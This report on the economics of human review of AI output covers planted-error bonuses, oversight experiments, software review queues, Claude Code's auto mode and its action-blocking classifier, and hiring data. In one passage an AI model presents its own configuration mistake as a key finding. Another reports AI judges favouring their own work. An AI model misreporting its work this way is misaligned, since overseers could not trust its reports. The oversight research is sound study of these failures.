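If 5% of items contain planted errors and a reviewer gets a $20 bonus for catching each one, checking everything earns an average of 0.05 × $20, or $1 an item. That just covers the effort of checking, so a slightly larger bonus makes checking worthwhile. The expected pay doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, so it stays at about $1 even when genuine errors are extremely rare. Since one check in twenty goes to a planted error, each genuine item costs about $1.05 to check, plus the cost of preparing the planted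 errors. The employer can then afford checks until the AI's error rate falls almost to 0.01%, the point at which they stop being worth the effort.

The planted errors have to be realistic. If reviewers can recognise half of them at a glance, they can collect those bonuses without checking anything else. Checking the remaining items then earns only $0.50 each, which doesn't cover the effort.

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to create planted errors. The employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, but the resulting errors may not resemble the AI's natural mistakes. It can also reuse past AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look genuine, but they are limited in supply and can't include the kinds of error that every past reviewer missed.

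The employer must also discourage false alarms, because a reviewer who only has to flag errors could flag every item without reading it and still collect $1 an item. When the AI errs on 1% of items, a penalty of about $1.10 for flagging a good item removes the gain from doing this. Alternatively, the employer can pay only when the reviewer supplies the right answer, as in Yin and colleagues' model.

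Planting errors suits some work better than others. A software firm can insert a known bug into a proposed change, as long as it removes the bug if the reviewer misses it. Planting an error in a business strategy is harder when experts disagree about the right strategy.

Yin and colleagues combined planted errors with a method for choosing which items people should label, and tested the combination in simulations based on a US post-election survey and a protein dataset. It produced estimates as precise as those of the comparison methods, at about 80% lower cost for the survey and 70% lower for the proteins. The simulated labellers responded to incentives exactly as assumed in the model, so the results don't show how real reviewers would behave.

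Planted errors might also help reviewers keep their skills. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a "reliability paradox" about skill, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. People learn from diagnosing AI failures and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. The share of cases they must work on to stay equally skilled is

γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a failure teaches, and γ is how much skill fades with each case left to the AI. If φ is ten times γ, people must work on 50% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, but 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Adding planted errors to 5% of cases would bring the 91% down to about 63%, if catching a plant teaches as much as catching a real failure.

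### When firms stop asking for careful work

A firm may respond to the cost of vigilance by redesigning the job so that it no longer requires careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can make a high or a low effort. High effort costs the worker c_H and always produces good work, while low effort costs c_L and produces good work with probability q. If the worker can't be paid less than zero, the firm must pay at least

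(c_H − c_L)/(1 − q)

for good work to get high effort. If low effort means approving AI output unread, then 1 − q is the AI's error rate and the formula becomes c/ε.

Fahn and colleagues focus on a different effect of AI. They assume it makes passable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier, so the extra effort needed to go from passable to excellent increases. They base this on studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. The assumption is plausible for drafting, but those studies didn't measure how much effort careful checking takes.

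Say a day's good work is worth $300 to the firm, and low effort produces it 80% of the time. The worker could get the equivalent of $40 a day elsewhere. AI reduces the worker's cost of high effort from $50 to $40 and of low effort from $30 to $10.

| Per day | Careful job before AI | Careful job with AI | Low-effort job with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| Worker's gain after effort | $50 | $110 | $40 |
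| Firm's average profit | $200 | $150 | $190 |

Before AI, the firm does best by offering the careful job. With AI, it would have to raise pay by half to keep the worker careful, so it switches to the low-effort job. This leaves the worker and the firm each $10 a day worse off than before, even though AI has made both kinds of effort easier. The firm would prefer that nobody used AI, but it may not be able to stop employees from quietly using chatbots.

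Fahn and colleagues call the careful jobs, where workers have discretion and responsibility for quality, "good", and the low-effort jobs, where standardised, satisfactory work is enough, "bad". They argue that the same reasoning applies when AI writes a first draft and a person is responsible for checking it. A reviewer's job could then shrink to following a checklist even though better judgment would still prevent expensive mistakes.

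Reviewers are harder to motivate when they are helping to train their replacements. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, point out that dismissal is a weaker threat when the job will end anyway once the AI has learned it, so the firm must pay a higher rent to prevent shirking. They find that a credible bonus for completing the training, equal to the worker's rent without AI, removes this extra cost. If a reviewer's corrections become training data, the bonus would have to be large enough to make up for losing the job.

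These costs can arise even when skilled reviewers are plentiful. If the software team's three displaced developers offer to review code for less, the firm can lower the basic wage. But they would still be tempted to approve changes unread, and would need the same bonus to resist. In Fahn and colleagues' model, when workers' other options are already poor, worsening those options doesn't reduce the pay that careful work requires. It only makes low-effort workers cheaper to hire, so a firm with plenty of qualified applicants may be more likely to settle for reviewers who don't look closely.

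## Experiments on whether human review improves AI work

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that careful human review improves AI work. In experiments, people improve the work of weak models but can make a strong model's work worse, and they miss many errors even when looking for them.

### When a better model doesn't lead to better work

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. He randomly gave each of them either no AI or one of thirteen language models in a chat window. Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or analysing test results. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the work out of 7. A participant earned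 $15 for acceptable work and $30 if the grade was 5 or higher.

On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had the models' unaided answers graded by the same standard. Their scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training computing power, and the best models scored above 6. But people who used the best models averaged about 4.35, the same as people who used the weakest.

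| | AI alone | Person using the AI | Difference the person made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

With the weaker models, a person and an AI who would each have scored about 3.5 alone scored 4.3 together. By Merali's estimates, people stop improving a model's work once the model scores 4.35 alone, and a model needs about fifty times as much training compute to get there from 3.5. Training compute grew about sixfold a year across the models in the experiment, so roughly two years of growth were enough to take a model from 3.5 to the point where the average participant no longer improved its work.

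Better AI models saved people time, about 8% for each year of progress. In Gans and Goldfarb's economic model, workers use saved time to do their remaining tasks better. Merali's participants had a reason to stop early instead, because a task paid the same however long it took.

Participants were also paid more for better work, and would probably have doubled their pay by submitting the best models' answers unedited. Many may not have recognised how good those answers were. Others may never have seen answers that good, because they wrote their own prompts and may have asked for the wrong thing. The experiment measures everything a person does with a chatbot, including both prompting and review.

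### A bottleneck or an unnecessary step?

The flat grades have two possible explanations, which lead to opposite advice. People may be the bottleneck. If they can recognise and use good work only up to a certain standard, a better model is wasted on them, and the firm should train them or hire better people. Alternatively, the human step may have stopped adding value. In that case, people complemented the AI while it was weak, but the firm would now get better work without them.

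To tell these apart, we would need to know whether highly skilled people using the strongest models can beat those models working alone, which we can't learn from average grades. If they can, skill is still a complement to AI and worth paying for. If they only do less damage than less skilled people, the firm has no reason to keep the human step.

For the typical participant, the second explanation fits better, because the unedited work scored higher. Autor's condition for complements, that the firm can't do without the step, didn't hold. Training in the "third skill" Cachon describes, knowing when to trust the AI, could still have raised the grades a lot. A participant who learned only to leave a good draft alone might have gone from 4.3 to 6. But the firm would then be paying a wage for work no better than the AI's alone.

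The experiment may understate the value of human review in a real firm for two reasons. The tasks were self-contained, so participants couldn't use what an employee knows about a client or a past project. The results were also average grades, which barely reflect rare, expensive mistakes. A reviewer who makes most reports slightly worse could still be worth having if they stop the one that would lose the firm a client.

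The flat result also doesn't hold for every kind of work. Merali (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute raised the grades of their work by 0.18 standard deviations. If the consultants' and analysts' grades had risen at that rate, a model with a hundred times the compute would have added roughly 0.6 points. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones. So better AI can improve work that involves a person, though the improvement is larger when the person contributes less.

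### Which errors people miss

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people check an AI agent's work. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a written log and screenshots of each step an AI agent takes as it browses the web.

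In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They still got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

Most of the mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which changes the price. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items, although the cart contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

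In the second study, participants came back to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right. They had one of three hand-prepared summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, or a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to that process. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different questions and people spent about a third longer on the checklist.

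The third study was a fairer test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the plain log for the other four.

| | Plain log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
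| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. People caught no more errors with the new interface. They made two more correct judgments because they accepted more correct answers. They caught errors faster, but they also felt more confident when they missed one. The green check marks may have contributed to that confidence, since the interface showed one even when the agent had wrongly concluded that a requirement was met.

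Because these results come from only twelve people, they are consistent with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. The rise in false confidence is barely distinguishable from chance.

Whether review is worth paying for depends partly on the share of faults reviewers catch. In the earlier example of two competing software firms, a $100 review paid for itself once a fault cost the firm $2,000, assuming reviewers caught every fault. If they catch 13 in 24, the fault has to cost about $3,700. The new interface shortened the average check by 5%, which would lower that threshold only to about $3,500. An interface that helped people catch three-quarters of the faults would lower it to about $2,700, so a firm investing in tools should care more about detection than speed.

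Software reviewers who know their own code may do better than people checking facts about aquariums. But half the answers in this study were wrong, so participants had more reason to look closely than a reviewer who sees one fault in every hundred items.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

These sessions lasted an hour, but over months or years overseers could also lose the skills they need, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

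Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue, so the user starts to approve out of habit. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent learns to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage more careless approvals.

This paper presents an argument and a review of existing research, with no new experiment. The most relevant study it cites on lost skill is Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which was conducted in several hospitals and reported a risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. Because the study was observational, other changes over the same period could explain part of the result.

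Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity and found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This suggests they were thinking less about the essay, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at finding errors. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on programmers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive.

These findings are stronger evidence that people pay less attention while using AI than that they lose the ability to judge its work. The distinction matters to firms because a tired reviewer needs a break, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining. To show that oversight causes the loss, researchers would have to assign some people to oversee agents for months and others to do the work by hand, then test how well both groups find errors. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these effects vary between workplaces.

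Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't explain why people would fail to adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these are necessary but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust, as seems to have happened with Grunde-McLaughlin's new interface.

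One proposed remedy for overreliance on AI is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, steps of this kind reduced overreliance, although users seem to dislike them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a related result from Chen and Chan (2024) on creative work. Non-experts got closer to experts' quality when they wrote something themselves and the AI commented on it. When the AI wrote the main content, experts did worse, because its draft anchored their thinking. A firm might therefore get more from its best people by asking for their judgment before it shows them the AI's work.

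Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, as airport security does with fake threats in X-ray images of baggage. Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors as a way to pay for effort. Mitchell and colleagues would use them to measure attention, and a reviewer who missed several would get a break or more training. But the same data could end up in performance reviews, and reviewers might then concentrate on finding the planted errors.

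To keep their skills, overseers would regularly do the underlying work without AI. This is expensive when review is scarce, so a firm has the least time for practice when it depends most on its reviewers' judgment. For the software team in the first section, each hour of practice takes an hour away from review and costs the firm $990 in delayed or lost releases.

### Can AI judge the work instead?

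If people miss errors and may lose their skills, a firm has more reason to hand the judging to an AI. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested how close six models came to the standard it sets for its staff. It gave them eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much background as a new employee and got one attempt without help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

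*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human reviewer who asked why so many answers were missing would have caught the mistake.

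Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard in a second round from November. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score may be a poor guide to whether a firm can trust a model with judgment.

AI judges can also be biased in favor of their own work over a person's. If a model can't identify when a person's version is better, it won't detect when its own work needs a person's help, and a firm that uses it to choose between drafts will sometimes discard the better one.

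More capable models may still be biased towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. A firm could avoid having a model grade its own work by using another company's model as the judge, but the two models might still miss the same errors.

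Epoch's results seem to conflict with Merali's, in which the best models easily outscored people. The difference probably lies in the tasks and the people. Merali's tasks were short and self-contained, and the unaided participants averaged only half marks. Epoch's tasks required background knowledge and a sense of what matters, and the people in the comparison were specialists at the organisation that set them. A specialist can add a lot to work that meets 65% of their requirements.

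However, Epoch's test is small, and its own staff set the standard. The test also measured AI working alone, so it shows that there was room for a reviewer to improve the work, but not how much one would have. That room can disappear quickly. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

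Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI researchers should routinely test people and AI together, because tests of AI alone encourage developers to build replacements for people. But such tests are slow. The agents in Grunde-McLaughlin's last two studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and companies now use much stronger models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest running quick early tests with AI systems that imitate human users, then testing with real people before a system goes into use. They accept that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias, which are among the main reasons real overseers miss errors.

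## Field data from software teams: review queues and automatic approval

Software teams keep records of how real reviewers work, including when they are tired and busy. A team's code-hosting system logs the size of each pull request, how long it waits, who comments on it and whether anyone later reverts it. AI output has also grown fastest in software, so these logs offer the closest test of whether human review becomes the bottleneck.

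### More code and longer waits

The software company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools. In April 2026, ten months after the company set its target of doubling output, developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

Careful review became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments from a person took at least 63 hours from the first commit to the merge, when the change joins the main code. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more changes skipped careful review and merged quickly, not because reviewers had caught up.

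Code review at Meta came under similar pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, lines of code per change more than doubled and changes per developer rose 51%. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

The broadest figures come from Faros AI, which has an interest in the result because it sells software that helps managers find bottlenecks. Its 2025 data cover more than 10,000 developers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer. The DORA metrics, a standard set that includes how often an organisation releases software and how often a release fails, did not measurably improve.

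These figures don't measure how long a person spends reading a change, because the logs mostly record when a change arrives and when someone responds. For reading time, we have only reviewers' own accounts. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird et al., 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at Microsoft and interviews with 24 others, conducted in the summer of 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% had found it harder to keep up with the volume and 22% had found it easier. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said of impatient colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Only 9% of the people invited took part in the survey, so it may overrepresent those with strong feelings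 about review.

### Who reviewed the extra code?

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to have:

| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
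| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed (alone or as well as a person) | 19 | 260 |

Reviewers continued to do careful work. The number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. But only about one in eight of the extra pull requests received such a review. The rest were approved without comment or got no human review. This is close to what the bottleneck models predict when each person's attention is fixed and AI output keeps growing.

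AI developers may be further along in reducing human code review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew.

Studies of public GitHub projects differ on how often humans review pull requests written by AI agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for code written by people, which suggests that some projects were careless at first and then became stricter. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026)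 found recorded reviews on 71% of agents' pull requests, and 58% of those had been reviewed only by an AI, which leaves about 30% with any recorded human review.

The studies use different samples, and only the first figure is limited to merged code. Whether agents' code appears to get more independent review than human code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code appears to get more independent review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Either choice is defensible, because the developer knows what the change is supposed to do but also wants it approved.

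Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30% in earlier reviews to 37% in later ones, and their comments per review fell by about a fifth as they gained experience. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the increase in approvals.

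Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. That is weak evidence, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will approve the change and write little. The agents were also improving during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) adds some doubt about the habit explanation. It found no change over several months in linguistic markers of useful comments, such as specificity, when people reviewed agents' code.

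### Defects after the merge

If thinner review let many more faults through, we would expect teams to undo or repair more changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project in the week after merging an AI-written change than in the week after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier.

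Faros AI reported 9% more bugs at teams that used AI heavily. Those teams also merged 98% more pull requests, so bugs per pull request would have fallen by almost half if Faros AI measured both figures in the same way. But in the Microsoft survey, 40% of developers said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

These data show no sign of a sudden collapse in quality. But quick reversals and fixes are a poor guide to undiscovered security holes, or to code that will be hard to change in two years. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a project's acceptance of a change was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

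### Letting agents act without asking

Developers have to decide how closely to supervise a coding agent before anyone reviews a pull request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a restricted environment, which took effort to set up, or by turning off the permission checks.

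Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

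This may be better-aimed checking, but the figures don't establish it. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace those refusals. Not all interruptions are corrections, either. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparisons also covered only users who had signed up within the previous five months, so those who had reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

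Other figures in the same study are mixed. Anthropic's staff intervened less often between August and December 2025, down from 5.4 to 3.3 times per session, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so checking less was probably reasonable. Among outside developers who build on Anthropic's models, however, a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. We would expect the opposite if people focused on difficult work, although complex tasks also have too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

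According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, thirteen times the rate at which they refuse single actions.

The difference is the best evidence in these data that people save their attention for decisions that matter. The evidence is limited, since users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and approving a good plan doesn't prevent a harmful command later. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

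A 97% approval rate could be sensible if nearly all the commands are safe. To test this, Anthropic had a vendor insert one dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but the result suggests that many people are checking routine prompts less, not just saving their attention for something else.

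In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The same classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test.

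Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product. The company says that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, though they may already have been more productive. If auto mode did cause the increase, removing manual approval created more work for the people who review pull requests.

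### How teams responded

Of the four responses to a scarce human step, AI review is the most widespread and the best documented. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. In the Microsoft survey, 82% of developers had used AI for review themselves, and 93% had seen an automated reviewer comment on a pull request. Many of these developers use AI to help them review, so these figures don't mean that AI has replaced human reviewers on most changes.

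AI review hasn't clearly shortened the queue. Most developers in the Microsoft survey who answered questions about using AI for review said it had made their reviews faster and better. But Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

AI review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied how GitHub's Copilot reviewer affected maintainers, the people who look after a project. After its adoption, maintainers reviewed 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in total. People also submitted 8% more pull requests, though smaller ones. If authors submit more because they expect the AI to find their mistakes, reviewing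 the extra submissions will take up some of the time it saves.

Bypassing human review is also well documented, though in fewer places. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32%, and the company began approving some changes automatically. Some firms skip human review on principle. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

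Meta's system, called RADAR, combines bypass, AI review and rationing. It first excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial-reporting rules. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, and a language model reviews the code for signs of risk. A change that passes every stage, including automated checks, can go into the product without human review. For code that people write, RADAR by default considers only the safest 5% of changes. For trusted automated sources, which mostly do routine work such as removing unused code, it can consider up to the safest 50%.

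By the time of the study, RADAR had put more than 331,000 changes into Meta's products. Teams had to undo RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR selects changes because they are unlikely to cause trouble, which could explain much of the difference. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, so a change in that group is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it. The safer group would have a much better record even if review made no difference. The results still suggest that Meta can identify many changes that need little human attention.

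Rationing of review also seems to be common, but the evidence comes mainly from developers' own reports. In the Microsoft survey, 57% of those asked had become more selective about what they examined within a pull request, and 40% sorted their queue by importance or by where they could help most. Teams also tried to reduce the work that reached reviewers. Respondents most often named asking authors to review their own changes first as one of the two most helpful strategies, followed by explaining what a change was meant to do. Only 18% had used, or seen others use, a rule that blocks very large changes.

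Investment in human reviewers was less common. About 31% of those asked had seen their organisation assign more people or hours to review, and only 12% had seen training or dedicated knowledge-sharing sessions. Few ranked either among the most helpful strategies, perhaps partly because few had experienced them. At He and colleagues' company, the number of reviewers grew, but far more slowly than the number of pull requests.

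Bodkin and colleagues propose investing in understanding as well as review time. In their "comprehension audits", developers at AI companies would have to explain selected pieces of AI-assisted research to an independent auditor without AI help. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that requires this, so its costs and benefits are unknown.

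### Does a longer queue make review more valuable?

A company that requires approval for every change will have a longer review queue when AI triples its output, even if the reviewers never find a fault. In the first section's example, an extra hour of review was worth $990 because the team released nothing without approval. Without that rule, the hour would be worth only the damage it prevents. If a fault costs $5,000 and a reviewer catches half of all faults, the hour would be worth $125 on average when 5% of changes are faulty. When 1% are faulty, it would be worth only $25, well below the reviewer's wage, even though the queue would look the same.

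The company that He and colleagues studied reduced human review and saw no rise in reversals, which comes close to a test of that review's value. One explanation is that the missing reviews would have caught very little. But developers may also have chosen the safest changes to skip human review, the AI reviewers may have caught the faults instead, or the damage may take longer to appear. The available records aren't enough to separate these explanations.

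At the same company, AI adoption was associated with 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the increase was 12% and could have been due to chance. A team working on new code may therefore face a much longer review queue than a team maintaining an old system, where a mistake might be harder to spot. Teams also choose their tools and decide which changes to give to AI, so comparisons between heavy and light users partly reflect those choices.

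Merge rates don't measure how much agents can do without people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) points out that a project may reject an agent's change for reasons unrelated to the code, and may accept one only after a person repairs it. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2025 study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of those only after human revision. Outsiders also have little information about where people can intervene. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, and only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop the agent.

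Besides catching faults, review is also a way to mentor authors. In the Microsoft survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors now felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. If juniors learn less from review, a company could have fewer people able to oversee work in the future without seeing any change in its defect rate.

A company could measure the value of review more directly with an experiment. It could take changes that its system considers safe enough to skip human review, send a random half to reviewers anyway, and follow both groups for a year. Comparing the groups' incidents, repair costs and security flaws would show how much damage the reviewers had prevented. Meta already sorts its changes in a way that would allow this, but Adams and colleagues report no such experiment.

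## Labour-market data: pay and hiring for human judgment

Software logs record how long a change waits for review, but not how much employers will pay for a good reviewer. If AI has made human judgment a scarce complement to AI, employers should be competing for people who have it. They should raise pay for work that requires judgment relative to other pay, and hire at least as many people to do it as before.

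The test needs both parts, because pay and hiring can each change for other reasons.

| Relative pay | Number employed | How AI could cause this | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady or up | Judgment has become a scarcer complement | Demand for the field's services grew anyway |
| Up | Down | AI took the simple tasks, so fewer people qualify | Too few people entered the field years ago, or low-paid staff left and the average rose |
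| Steady | Steady or up | Displaced workers compete for the jobs and hold pay down | Employers are slow to change pay |
| Down | Up | AI took the expert tasks, so more people qualify | More people trained for the field |
| Down | Down | AI does the judging too | The field is in a downturn |

The test can also miss real scarcity. In the first section's example, an extra hour of review became worth $990 while the reviewer's wage stayed at $100.

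### Young and experienced workers

Some of the most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranked occupations by the extent to which language models could do their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

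Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

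The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost jobs in the most exposed occupations fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations.

We would expect this pattern if AI complements experienced people's judgment, but also if AI replaced juniors' work without changing the value of seniors. Experienced workers in exposed occupations kept up with those elsewhere but didn't clearly pull ahead.

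Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the AI does a task for the user or works on it with them. In occupations where doing the task for the user was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower. Where working with the user was one standard deviation more common, growth was 2.4 points higher for people aged 41 to 49 and about 1.5 points higher for those over 50. These small gains fit the idea that AI complements older workers, but they are limited evidence on demand for human judgment because working with an AI isn't the same as checking its output.

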